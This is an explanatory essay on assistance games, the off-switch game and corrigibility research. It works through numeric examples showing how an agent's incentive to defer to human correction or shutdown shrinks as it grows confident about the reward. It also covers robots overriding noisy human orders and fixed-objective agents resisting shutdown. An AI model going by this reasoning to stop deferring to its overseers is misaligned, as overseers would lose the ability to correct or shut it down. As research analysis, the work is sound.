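# How an agent's caution fades as it becomes sure of the reward

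## How uncertainty about the reward makes an agent cautious

A reward function assigns each situation or action a number for how good it is for the person served. A robot's reward function might give 5 to a hot coffee on the desk and −20 to the same coffee on the carpet. AI designers have mostly chosen the objective themselves and built the machine to pursue it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls this the standard model of AI. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) argues that this model fails outside the laboratory because people can seldom state what they want completely and correctly. In a textbook example, a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best plan is to dump the dirt back out and clean it up again.

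Russell's alternative is a machine that pursues what people want while remaining unsure what that is. This uncertainty about the reward gives the agent reasons to ask before acting, defer to correction and keep its options open by avoiding steps it cannot reverse. *Caution* here means doing these things because of that uncertainty. As the agent learns from feedback what people want, it loses the uncertainty that made it cautious.

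### Learning a reward from choices

The agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible reward functions before any feedback arrives. A household robot might start by giving equal odds to its owner preferring coffee and preferring tea. When the agent sees a person make a choice, it multiplies each reward function's prior probability by the chance that someone with that reward function would have made that choice, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The resulting distribution is called the posterior. Suppose a coffee lover picks coffee four mornings in five and a tea lover picks it one morning in five. After seeing its owner pick coffee once, the robot raises its probability that she prefers coffee from 50% to 80%. After seeing her pick it a second time, it raises that probability to 94%.

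The "four mornings in five" is an assumption about how people choose, and the agent cannot learn anything without some such assumption. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), made the probability of a choice proportional to exp(α × the value of that choice), where α is the person's skill at choosing. At α = 0 she picks at random, and at a very large α she almost always picks the best option. With α = 1 and two options, she picks the worse one about 48% of the time if the difference in value is 0.1, and less than 1% of the time if it is 5. This is the *noisily rational human*, who chooses better options more often and makes large mistakes less often than small ones. For example, she may well pick the duller of two sandwiches, but she will hardly ever pick one with nuts she is allergic to.

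### The assistance game

An assistance game is a model in which a human and an agent share one reward function that only the human knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) gave the standard definition in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. At the start, a situation and a reward parameter, θ, are drawn at random from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees θ. In every round, both players observe the situation, act, and see what the other did, and θ determines the reward they share. The agent doesn't have to be programmed to be curious, because learning about θ is a way for it to earn more reward.

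In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Dylan Hadfield-Menell contrasted assistance games with plain imitation. A robot watches someone get up, wash her face and fetch a coffee. If it adopts her reward function as its own, it washes its own face and tries to drink coffee. If it is playing an assistance game, it has the coffee ready the next morning while she is still washing her face.

The 2016 paper gives an example with paperclips and staples. The person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, and the robot starts out treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, two paperclips when it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. Without seeing her choice, the robot could do no better than make 50 of each, for a reward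 of 50. Seeing her choice raises its expected reward to about 67, because two times in three it can make 90 of the item she favours.

She also has a reason to teach the robot. At θ = 0.49 she slightly prefers staples, and making two of them would earn her 1.02, against 1.00 for one of each. But in the best joint strategy for this game she makes one of each, because the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. If she made two staples, the robot would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her.

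Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that every such game has an optimal way of playing in which the robot's actions depend only on the current situation and its posterior. Any caution it shows when playing that way therefore depends on the same two things, and a change in the posterior can change the caution even if the situation stays the same.

### The off-switch game

An agent with a fixed objective has a motive to stop people from switching it off, whatever the objective is, because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about the reward removes this motive, and built the smallest assistance game that could test this. A robot is considering one action, worth U to a human. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can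 act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, or defer by announcing the action and letting her decide whether it goes ahead.

| Robot's move | Payoff if she would allow the action | Payoff if she would forbid it |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | U | 0 |

If the human is rational, they allow the action exactly when U is at least 0. A robot that maximises expected reward then never loses by deferring, and it strictly gains if it gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

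Acting at once is worth the average of U and switching off is worth 0, so without her help the robot can get the larger of the two. Deferring replaces every negative value of U with 0, so the robot gets the average of max(U, 0). This average is at least as high as either alternative, because max(U, 0) is never below U or 0. The gain from deferring is the expected size of the losses she prevents if the robot would otherwise have acted, or of the benefits she allows if it would otherwise have switched itself off.

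*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). Rob, a software assistant, can book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob can tell, the booking is worth anything between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking outright therefore has an expected value of 10, the midpoint. If Rob instead proposes the booking and waits, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, in which case the hotel is worth 30 to her on average. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. Deferring to Alice therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking outright.

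The result depends on Alice's decision carrying information about U. If she decided by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth 5, and Rob should just book. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues generalize this by replacing the human with a chance event, such as lightning that sometimes cuts the robot's power. Deferring to lightning is never better than the better of acting and switching off. People who usually, but not always, choose what is best fall between Alice and the lightning, and with them the robot's choice depends on how uncertain it is about U. The theorem also assumes the human knows U completely. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues object that earlier theory of this kind assumes people know everything the AI knows, which is false in many of the settings where shutdown matters most.

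### Why Alice's answer is worth something

The 8 points are an instance of the value of information: the gain in expected reward from learning something before choosing. Slides by Russell (2017) make the same connection, setting the off-switch theorem beside the classical result that this value is never negative. Neth gives the version that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Suppose an agent will learn which of several possibilities holds, at no cost, and will then pick the best action given what it has learned. Its expected reward, averaged over what it might learn, is at least as high as if it had picked the best action straight away. The worst that can happen, in expectation, is that the news makes no difference to the choice. (Neth doubts that real AI agents would meet all of the theorem's conditions.)

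In the hotel case, a "yes" from Alice changes nothing, since Rob was going to book anyway. A "no", which she gives four times in ten, makes Rob drop a booking that would have been worth −20 to her on average. Consulting her is therefore worth 0.4 × 20 = 8. All of this value comes from the answers that would change what Rob does, so if no answer could change it, consulting her would be worth nothing.

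### Deferring, asking and keeping options open

An agent defers when it could act on its own estimate but lets a person decide, including whether to switch it off. When an agent asks, it gets the person's answer and then makes the decision itself. For example, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a robot learning to make coffee that asks what the button with the steam symbol does. If Alice is rational and well informed, Rob will do what she says whether it defers or asks. The difference matters once Rob suspects that her "no" might be a slip or a misheard "yes", because Rob can overrule her if it has only asked.

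Keeping options open lets an agent use information that arrives later, though it provides no information by itself. Imagine a cleaning robot that finds a box of old letters. Throwing them out frees some space, which is worth 2 if the owner doesn't want them, but the value is −30 if she does. The robot thinks there is a 5% chance that she wants them. Throwing them out now is worth 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 30 = 0.4 on average, a little better than leaving them for good. But if she is coming home tomorrow and will say whether she wants them, the robot leaves the box alone tonight, because waiting lets it throw the letters out only if she doesn't want them, which is worth 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 on average.

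*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) models situations like this as a special assistance game. The agent learns the true reward function only after a delay that it cannot shorten. Until then, the best behaviour balances expected reward against the ability to do well later under many different reward functions. On this account, a harmful side effect is a loss of potential value under the true reward function, whichever that turns out to be.

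A robot can also have reasons to leave things alone that depend little on what it might learn later. In slides by Russell (2019), someone asks a robot to fetch coffee and says nothing about the rest of the house. The request is evidence that coffee is worth more than the robot had assumed. Its ignorance about everything else does no harm as long as it leaves everything else as it was. That is usually a good policy, because people arranged the house according to their preferences. *AvE* (2020) protects the person's options instead of the agent's. Its assistant tries to increase the person's control over her surroundings without trying to infer her goal, so that she can still reach whatever state she turns out to want.

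### Uncertainty that nothing will resolve

Now suppose the owner of the letters has moved abroad and left no address. The robot is as unsure as before, with the same 5%, but it can no longer get an answer. Throwing the letters out is worth 0.4 and leaving them is worth 0, so it throws them out, just as it would if it were certain the clear-out was worth 0.4.

Ramachandran and Amir proved for sequential decisions in general that the plan with the highest expected value is the one that is best for the average reward. A plan's value is a weighted sum of the rewards of the situations it leads to. The weights reflect how likely the plan is to reach each situation and how soon, so they depend on the plan and the environment, not on which reward function is the true one. Averaging the plan's value over the candidate reward functions therefore gives the same number as valuing the plan under the average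 reward function. In the stationery example, after the robot has seen two staples, its posterior covers every θ from 0 to 1/3. Because the learning phase is over, the robot acts as though θ were exactly 1/6.

An agent of this sort still takes unlikely disasters into account when it averages. If the penalty for losing the letters had been 50 instead of 30, the robot would have kept them. But it no longer has any reason to wait, ask, or hand over the decision in order to learn more. Russell makes the same point in *If We Succeed*: designers can replace an uncertain objective with its average when nothing will resolve the uncertainty, but not when more evidence could still arrive. A human who can switch the robot off is a source of such evidence. The caution in the off-switch game therefore requires both an uncertain reward and the prospect of learning more about it.

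### Where the idea came from

The off-switch game was a reply to an earlier puzzle. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) named the property of not resisting correction or shutdown by the people responsible for an agent, and tried to write a utility function (their term for a reward function) that would produce this property. They wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, neither prevents nor provokes the press, builds only successors that also obey, and otherwise does its job. They proved that a simple bonus for shutting down can fail, because the agent will use resources to keep people away from the button if the bonus is too small, and to get someone to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming, if the bonus is too large. Hadfield-Menell's group changed the problem by making the press evidence about the reward, so that a robot trying to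 serve the human has its own reason to leave the button working.

The approach became the core of Russell's programme. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* sums it up in three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain about them, and human behaviour is the ultimate evidence of them. Researchers are still developing the framework. Earlier implementations handled at most about ten possible goals, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about 10^400. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version of the game. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) keeps the original elements, including a robot that updates a posterior over goals after each human action.

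However, the theorems about switching off describe idealised agents. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that assistance games are primarily an analytical tool. Neth notes that nothing in a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility.

Soares and colleagues had doubted from the start that uncertainty would be enough. They imagined an agent whose task is to maximise people's internal satisfaction and which is unsure whether opiates or stimulants do that better. It would study the question carefully, but it would also resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it would still be certain that its task was to maximise internal satisfaction.

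Another worry is that an agent may have little reason to keep deferring once it has learned nearly everything its feedback can teach it, even when the rule is right and the learning goes well. The off-switch theorem describes a single decision, given the robot's belief at that moment. Suppose Rob has been booking hotels for Alice for a year and now thinks this one is worth between −10 and 90 to her. Booking outright is worth 40, and by Neth's arithmetic deferring is worth 40.5. Rob still does best to defer, but the advantage has dropped from 8 to 0.5, and a loss of 0.5 from interrupting Alice at work would cancel it.

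## How the reasons for caution shrink as the belief narrows

Rob's gain from deferring to Alice fell from 8 to 0.5 because the average of its estimates rose. The estimates still covered a range 100 wide, so Rob was as uncertain as before. A year of bookings would normally narrow the range as well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out how the average and spread of a belief together determine the incentive to defer to a human who sometimes makes mistakes.

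In the model, the robot's belief about U, the action's value to the human, is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The human is noisily rational. If the robot defers, she allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β, the inverse of Ramachandran and Amir's skill α, measures how noisy her choices are. At β = 0.25, she wrongly refuses an action worth 1 about 2% of the time and one worth 0.25 about 27% of the time.

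### Deriving the incentive to defer

When the human's choices are noisy, the value of deferring to her is U times the probability that she says yes, averaged over the robot's belief about U. The incentive to defer is that value minus the larger of μ, the value of acting at once, and 0, the value of switching off.

Bell curves have a property that helps here. For any smooth function f, the average of U × f(U) equals μ times the average of f, plus σ² times the average slope of f. Let f be her probability of saying yes, and suppose μ is positive, so that the robot would otherwise act. Subtracting μ and collecting terms gives:

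incentive to defer = σ² × (average sensitivity of her choice to U) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the robot)

The same formula holds when μ is negative. The robot would then have switched itself off, and she overrules it by letting the action go ahead.

Sensitivity is how much the human's probability of saying yes rises for each unit increase in U. It is highest for actions worth about 0, where a small difference in value can change her decision, and close to zero for actions that are clearly good or bad. The robot averages it over its belief about U. Lightning has a sensitivity of zero because it is equally likely to strike whether the action is good or bad, and so does a human who decides by tossing a coin. The variance multiplies the sensitivity because the human's judgement is more useful to a robot that has more to learn from it.

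The subtracted term is the expected loss from deferring if her interventions were unrelated to U. For example, a robot that expects the action to be worth 1, and expects her to block it 18% of the time, would lose 0.18 on average if she blocked it at random. The sensitivity term adds back the value of her decisions depending on U.

With μ = 1, σ = 1 and β = 0.25, the sensitivity term is 0.24 and the overruling term is 0.18, so the robot gains 0.06 by deferring. If the standard deviation is halved to 0.5 and nothing else changes, the variance falls from 1 to 0.25, and the average sensitivity falls a little because less of the belief lies near zero. The sensitivity term drops to 0.05, but the overruling term drops only to 0.07. Deferring now loses 0.02, so the robot acts without her.

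### Counting the observations

Feedback narrows the robot's belief, so we can use the formula to calculate how much feedback the robot needs before it stops deferring. Suppose the robot starts with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and receives noisy readings of U, each with noise variance 4. The readings might be her ratings of similar actions. Her orders could also serve as readings, so a robot can narrow its belief just by being obedient. After n readings, the variance is 4/(4 + n). To isolate the effect of narrowing, suppose also that the readings average 1, so the mean stays at 1.

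| Readings so far | Standard deviation | Incentive, rational human | Incentive, noisy human (β = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.083 | +0.06 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.0042 | −0.02 |
| 60 | 0.25 | 0.000002 | −0.02 |

With a rational human, the robot's incentive to defer never reaches zero, in line with the off-switch theorem. But the harm she might prevent becomes less probable, and the incentive shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of readings. After 60 readings, it is less than two millionths of the action's expected value. The incentive eventually falls below any fixed penalty for asking. If the penalty for interrupting her is 0.01, the robot stops deferring after the eighth reading.

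With the noisy human, deference ends without any such cost. The robot is indifferent after the fourth reading and acts alone from the fifth. The human sometimes blocks a good action or lets a bad one through, and these mistakes lose between 0.02 and 0.03 on average in every row of the table. The losses she prevents shrink as the robot learns, and after four readings they no longer exceed the losses she causes.

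The robot defers to this kind of human only as long as σ² is greater than 2|μ|β. At the break-even point, σ² = 2|μ|β, the refusals the robot expects from her are spread symmetrically around U = 0, so the gains she blocks equal the losses she prevents. In the example, the break-even variance is 0.5, which the robot reaches after four readings.

Under the same rule, how long the robot defers also depends on the mean, which in practice would change as readings came in. If the mean settled at 0.5 instead of 1, the robot would keep deferring until the twelfth reading. At 1.5 it would stop after the second, and at 2 it would have no reason to defer even at the start. At 0 it would never stop, however narrow its belief became, because it would have no preference of its own for her mistakes to override. The robot therefore stays cautious longest when a decision looks nearly balanced to it, and loses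 its caution soonest when it expects the action to do a lot of good.

None of this depends on the true value of U, so a robot whose readings were all off in the same direction would stop deferring on the same schedule as one with accurate readings.

### Committing to something irreversible

The reason to keep options open shrinks in a similar way, as an example with two possible goals shows. A workshop robot has one length of oak left. The owner wants it made into either a shelf or a table leg, and a wrong cut ruins the wood. The right cut is worth 1 and the wrong cut 0. The robot can also wait for the owner to come in and say which one to make, but the delay lowers the value by 0.05, so waiting is worth 0.95.

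The robot has picked up some hints, each three times as likely to come from an owner who wants the shelf as from one who doesn't. Starting from even odds, one hint makes the odds 3 to 1 in favour of the shelf, two make them 9 to 1, and three make them 27 to 1. After two hints, cutting the shelf has a 1 in 10 chance of being a mistake and is worth 0.9, so the robot waits. After three, the chance of a mistake is 1 in 28 and cutting is worth about 0.96, so the robot cuts. One time in 28 it destroys the oak, a mistake the owner could have prevented by answering a question.

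If the right cut is worth 100 instead of 1 and the penalty for waiting is still 0.05, the robot commits after seven hints instead of three. Each hint triples the odds, so a hundredfold increase in what the robot could lose makes it wait for only four more hints.

The robot also commits earlier if waiting is less useful. Suppose the owner is never coming back and the robot can only look for further hints, each of which reduces its reward by 0.05. Some hints may point to the table leg as strongly as others point to the shelf. The robot now cuts the shelf when the odds in its favour reach 9 to 1, accepting a 1 in 10 chance of ruining the wood. One more hint would have no value by itself, because even a contrary one would only bring the odds back to 3 to 1, and the robot would still cut the shelf. It would take three contrary hints in a row to make the robot favour the table leg, which it considers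 too unlikely to justify looking further.

A robot's belief can also be too strong for a person to correct even though the robot still learns from her actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves this for a human and a robot who take turns adding blocks to build one of two shapes, where only the human knows which shape she wants. At a certain point, someone building the first shape alone would have to put a block at the side, while someone building the second could equally well put it at the side or on top. A standard goal-inferring robot therefore treats a side block as twice as likely if she wants the first shape than if she wants the second. If she wants the first shape but the robot starts with more than 2/3 of its belief on the second, her side block only doubles the odds of the first. The second remains more likely, so the robot finishes it. The robot also finishes the second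 shape if she puts her block on top, so neither move lets her get the shape she wants.

A belief of 2/3 is far from certainty, but it is enough here because her move provides so little evidence under the robot's model of her. Assuming that she is more rational does not help. The same paper describes a robot that interprets her moves as deliberate signals, so a side block can settle the question. That robot remains correctable from any starting belief in the class of games the paper covers.

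### Other beliefs and other kinds of mistake

The break-even rule above assumes a bell-curve belief and a human whose mistakes follow a particular pattern. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops both assumptions. When there are only two options, any mistake means choosing the other one, so the paper treats an error-prone human as a rational one who, with some probability, is trying to minimise her utility. The robot's choice then depends on just five numbers: the chance that the action is good, how good it is on average if so, how bad it is on average if not, and how often the human judges correctly in each case.

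By their proof, deferring beats acting if the losses the human would prevent outweigh the gains she would wrongly block. Suppose Alice judges hotels correctly 90% of the time. In the original example, the booking is bad four times in ten, with an average loss of 20, and good six times in ten, with an average gain of 30. Alice prevents an expected loss of 0.4 × 0.9 × 20 = 7.2 and blocks an expected gain of 0.6 × 0.1 × 30 = 1.8, so Rob should defer. After the year of bookings, the hotel is bad only one time in ten, with an average loss of 5, and good nine times in ten, with an average gain of 45. Alice now prevents 0.45 and blocks 4.05, so Rob should book without deferring to her.

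Put differently, Alice had to be right 69% of the time to be worth deferring to at the start, and 99% of the time a year later. She hasn't become any worse at choosing hotels. (A noisily rational Alice would do better than this, since she would seldom refuse a hotel worth 45 to her. The 90% applies to large and small mistakes alike.)

Both of these models take the robot's belief as given. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds learning. The human first sends the robot a set of her choices as a message. In one example, she compares risottos made with different amounts of butter. The robot fits a statistical model of her tastes to those choices and then considers replacing her usual recipe with a new one. It has the same three moves as in the original game.

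They proved that when the human is only boundedly rational, deferring to her can be the robot's best move only if it is uncertain about her utility. Uncertainty doesn't guarantee deference, because the robot still has to weigh it against her mistakes. They note that a robot that is certain would not defer to her even if it were wrong. If messages carry a penalty, a robot that is certain won't defer to a perfectly rational human either.

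Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices by an artificial human. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of her utility never deferred, as the proof implies. Robots that kept a distribution over her utility made much the same decisions whichever of three methods they used to compute it. They conclude that designers should not have robots estimate human utility with models that give only point predictions, such as standard neural networks.

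Keeping a distribution instead of a point estimate may help less than it seems to. A robot that keeps a distribution can defer at first, but if every message narrows the distribution, the robot behaves more and more like the one with the point estimate. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) extends the model, and its robot generally needs several rounds of messages to reduce its uncertainty and find the act the human would like best. Those rounds improve the robot's suggestions but also weaken its reason to let her veto them.

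The extended paper recommends that a human who values her role as supervisor should not penalise messages to the robot. This would remove the robot's reason to stop deferring to a rational human, but a noisy human's mistakes would still give it a reason to stop. The robot would also ignore the time that interruptions take from her. Easier communication does not always help either, because Garber and colleagues found that when the human and the AI each know things the other doesn't, allowing a limited exchange of messages can make the AI defer less.

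### Two robots and one supervisor

An appendix to *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) covers how robots stop deferring to a human as they learn. The paper models two robots, each with two ordinary moves and a third that hands its decision to a human. The robots know how often the human decides rationally, but they are unsure which of two games they are playing, meaning which payoffs she has in mind. Dable-Heath and colleagues mapped how the robots would play in equilibrium for every combination of belief and human rationality.

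In the simplest case, each robot has a move that is best whatever the other does, but neither knows which move it is. For example, two factory robots may be unsure which of two materials they should process. Under some conditions both robots hand their decisions to a supervisor, but they no longer both do so if they become sure enough which material is right while the supervisor can still make mistakes.

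In the appendix, Dable-Heath and colleagues consider robots that learn by updating their belief each time they observe noisy feedback from her. They hypothesize that the robots would converge on the game she actually wants them to play, and would "eventually lose corrigibility". Their evidence is the map, which shows what robots do at each level of certainty. They did not run the learning process, and they list it as future work. Given the single-robot results, the hypothesis is very plausible for robots that can't interfere with each other.

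Dable-Heath and colleagues also studied robots that were unsure whether they were in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where each player's best move depends on the other's. Robots that were nearly certain they were in such a game still handed over their decisions some of the time. Under some conditions, they did so more often as the supervisor became less rational, a result the researchers call counterintuitive. So with several robots, certainty about what the human wants need not end deference, because each robot may still be unsure what the others will do.

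### When the robot ought to stop asking

An agent's loss of caution is not necessarily a fault. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear, and the toddler would be very bad at judging whether something was wrong with the driving. They write that it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. Here μ is large, σ is small and β is enormous, so under the formula the car correctly drives on.

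The case covers adults too. Suppose the robot that has had twelve readings has an accurate belief. Each decision it hands to the noisy human leaves her 0.02 worse off on average, before counting the interruption. If it kept asking, it would be serving her worse by her own standards. Designers could prevent this fading by not letting a robot learn on the job, but Dable-Heath and colleagues point out that a coffee machine that never adapts can make coffee most people find acceptable, not coffee exactly to its owner's taste. A robot that asked before every action would also hardly count as autonomous. And a designer who programs in more uncertainty than the evidence supports gets a more deferential but less useful robot.

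Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask designers to represent the robot's uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. A robot with accurate uncertainty stops deferring when further deference would do its owner more harm than good.

Whether an agent should stop deferring then depends on whether its uncertainty is accurate, and too little uncertainty can do far more harm than too much. The robot with twelve readings expects to lose 0.02 by deferring. If the action is really worth −1, the human would refuse it 98% of the time, so deferring would save her 0.98. The robot gives only about a 3 in 100,000 chance to the action being that bad, so the possibility barely affects its calculation. But a designer who thinks there is more than about a 2% chance that the robot has made an error of this size should want it to keep deferring.

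## Obedience in a robot that learns preferences from orders

In the off-switch game, the robot decides whether to let a person choose before hearing what she would choose. Many real machines get their instructions first. When a household robot hears "tea, please", it gets both an order and new evidence about what its owner likes. The order can conflict with what the robot has already learned if her earlier orders suggest that she prefers coffee. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyzes how learning a person's preferences from her orders affects a robot's obedience.

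### Orders as evidence

Their model, the supervision POMDP, resembles an assistance game in which the human only gives orders. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of an agent that cannot see everything relevant to its decisions.) At each step she orders an action, and the robot then chooses whether to take that action or another. Every action has features, such as how strong or sweet a drink is. An action's reward is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the weight she gives it. These weights, θ, never change. Her orders are noisily rational.

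Most of the paper uses a simpler version, a repeated game in which each situation is independent of the one before. The robot cannot set up better options for later. It also cannot learn more by acting differently, because the human gives an order at every step whatever it does. It therefore has no reason to ask questions or keep options open, and the only kind of caution left to study is how readily it obeys her latest order.

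Milli and colleagues define *obedience* as the probability that the robot follows the order, and *autonomy advantage* as the average reward the robot earns beyond what it would have earned by following the order. A blindly obedient robot has an obedience of 1 and an autonomy advantage of 0, so a robot can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying.

The coffee and tea example shows both at work. The owner orders the drink she prefers four mornings in five. After two orders for coffee, the robot is 94% sure that she prefers coffee. On the third morning she orders tea. This lowers its confidence to 80%, so it makes coffee, because under its model the order was probably a slip. (The model has no place for someone who just fancies tea that day.)

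Suppose the preferred drink is worth 1 to her and the other is worth 0. If she prefers coffee, the robot eventually becomes practically certain of it. It then obeys four mornings in five and earns 1 every morning, while a blindly obedient robot earns 0.8 on average. The learning robot's obedience has therefore settled at 0.8 and its autonomy advantage at 0.2.

### Why the best robot sometimes disobeys

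The best robot in the repeated game takes the action with the highest reward under its posterior mean, the average of θ over its current belief. Ramachandran and Amir proved this result about average rewards for sequential decisions, and it applies here because the robot's action doesn't affect what it learns next. The robot can always follow the order, so picking the action it expects to be best does at least as well on average as obeying. This guarantee holds at every step, but it assumes that the robot has the right prior and the right model of how the human chooses her orders.

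A robot that learns preferences from orders is always obedient only if the human is perfectly rational. If she never makes mistakes, each order rules out every value of the reward parameter θ under which some other action would have been better. The action she has just ordered is therefore best under every remaining θ, and so also under their average. If she does make mistakes, a robot that learns θ will eventually recognise some of them and overrule her.

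Milli and colleagues also proved that a robot acting on any consistent estimate of θ eventually obeys the human only when her order is the best available. An estimate is consistent if the probability that it is right approaches 1 as orders accumulate. The robot's obedience falls to the rate at which she gives optimal orders. Its autonomy advantage rises to the full amount of reward her mistakes would have lost, so in the long run it is largest for the people who give the worst orders.

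Obedience fades because each new order has less influence on the robot's choice. When the first order arrives, the robot has only its prior to weigh against it. By the hundredth, it also has ninety-nine earlier orders, so the new one can change its choice only if its options were already nearly tied. In the off-switch game, a robot whose uncertainty about the reward is small enough stops deferring to a noisy human altogether. A robot that learns from orders still obeys the human's good ones, because it hears each order before acting and usually agrees with the good ones.

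### The first order and the wrong rationality

Computing a full posterior can take a lot of computation in complex environments, so designers may use an estimate that takes less. A maximum-likelihood robot uses the θ that makes the human's orders most probable and ignores the prior. A maximum-a-posteriori robot uses the most probable θ given both the prior and the orders.

These robots can treat the very first order differently. Suppose the household robot starts out 95% sure that its owner prefers coffee, and she orders tea. Its confidence in coffee drops only to 83%, so a robot using the posterior mean or the maximum-a-posteriori estimate makes coffee. A maximum-likelihood robot makes tea. Milli and colleagues proved that if any robot that acts on an estimate of θ would follow the first order, the maximum-likelihood robot follows it too. (After one order, larger weights always fit slightly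 better, so the designer has to cap their size for the estimate to exist.)

The builder in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* could not correct her robot because its prior outweighed the evidence from her move. A maximum-likelihood robot in its place would ignore the prior, infer from her block at the side which shape she wants, and finish it. But it would also finish that shape for someone who wanted the other one and happened to put her block at the side.

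Even a maximum-likelihood robot refuses some first orders. For example, a café robot might score coffees only by volume and caffeine content, which rise together. The large is best if the weights θ favor more, and the small is best if they favor less. No weights make the medium best, so the robot never follows an order for one. Milli and colleagues call an order *undominated* if some θ would make it optimal, and the maximum-likelihood robot follows a first order exactly when it is undominated.

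The maximum-likelihood robot also has the advantage of acting the same way whatever noise level β the designer assumes in the person's choices. Doubling β doubles the estimated weights, which leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. The actions of a robot that uses the posterior mean do depend on β, because its prior determines how large the weights are likely to be. In the tea example, the robot assumed that she slips one time in five. If it had assumed one time in a hundred, her order would have cut its confidence in coffee from 95% to 16%, and it would have made tea. This robot is too obedient if it overestimates her reliability and too disobedient if it underestimates it.

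Milli and colleagues see both results as reasons to prefer maximum likelihood to the theoretically optimal robot. They suggest the second result may help explain why maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which is equivalent to maximum likelihood with β fixed at 1, works well in practice.

This seems to clash with Benavoli and colleagues, whose robots never deferred when they kept only a single best estimate. The difference is that the maximum-likelihood robot already has the order when it acts, and its estimate includes that order. It obeys early on because it has little other evidence. If it had to decide whether to wait for an order, it would have no reason to, because it keeps no record of how unsure it is.

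### Obedience over a hundred orders

Milli and colleagues simulated robots that choose among 10 actions with 10 features each. They drew the human's weights and the features from bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1, and set β to 2. With these settings, the human picks the best action roughly half the time, and her orders earn about a third less reward than the best action would.

The maximum-likelihood robot obeys every order at first. Over a hundred steps, its obedience falls towards the rate at which the human's orders are optimal, while its autonomy advantage rises towards the maximum. With a noisier human, the advantage grows more slowly, because each order carries less information about θ, but it ends up larger. Someone who gives poor orders may therefore gain less at first than a careful person, even though she eventually gains more.

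The human in these runs chooses exactly as the robot assumes, and the robot knows every feature she cares about. Milli and colleagues think a real robot's model of human preferences will almost certainly be wrong, so they also simulated robots with the wrong features.

### Too many features and too few

In these simulations, the human still cared about ten features, but the robot saw anywhere from one feature to all ten plus ten irrelevant ones.

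Irrelevant features make the robot more obedient than it should be. Each one adds a weight that gives the robot another way to explain an order as deliberate, so it follows some orders that were mistakes. After ten orders, it loses some of the available advantage this way, but after a hundred it has learned that the extra features don't matter, and the loss has disappeared.

A robot whose model is missing features its owner cares about disobeys too much, and more orders do not fix this. Suppose a robot that fetches sandwiches knows only about price and taste, and its owner is allergic to nuts. She keeps ordering plain cheese, though the chicken satay is cheaper and tastier. The robot can explain this only as a series of mistakes, so it brings the satay. It learns more precisely from her other orders how she trades price against taste, which makes it more confident but teaches it nothing about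 nuts. With enough features missing, the robot earns less reward than a blindly obedient one, and Milli and colleagues write that the autonomy advantage can then become "the rebellion regret".

After many orders, a simulated robot that sees k of the ten features gets roughly √(k/10) of the best possible reward, while obeying every order gets about two-thirds of it. So the robot does worse than it would by obeying blindly when it is missing more than about half of the features. This estimate assumes that all ten features matter about equally, but when a robot makes a sandwich, a nut allergy matters much more than the other features.

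Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few. The robot then learns more slowly, but early on it errs toward obedience. This advice helps only if the features include the one that matters.

### Checking for missing features

A robot can also test whether its features are inadequate. In the burn-in test, it obeys a fixed number of orders without question, ten in the simulations, and checks whether a maximum-likelihood robot would have followed each one if it had been the first order given. With the right features, nearly all orders should pass, because the maximum-likelihood robot follows any first order that some weights can explain. If the share that passes is too far below 1, the robot stays obedient permanently. Otherwise it starts acting on its own estimate. In the simulations, robots with this test earned more reward than plain maximum-likelihood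 robots when features were missing, and did equally well when none were.

The test detects orders that no weights can explain, such as the medium coffee. It works well on a robot that is missing most of its features. With one feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can ever be best, so most orders fail the test.

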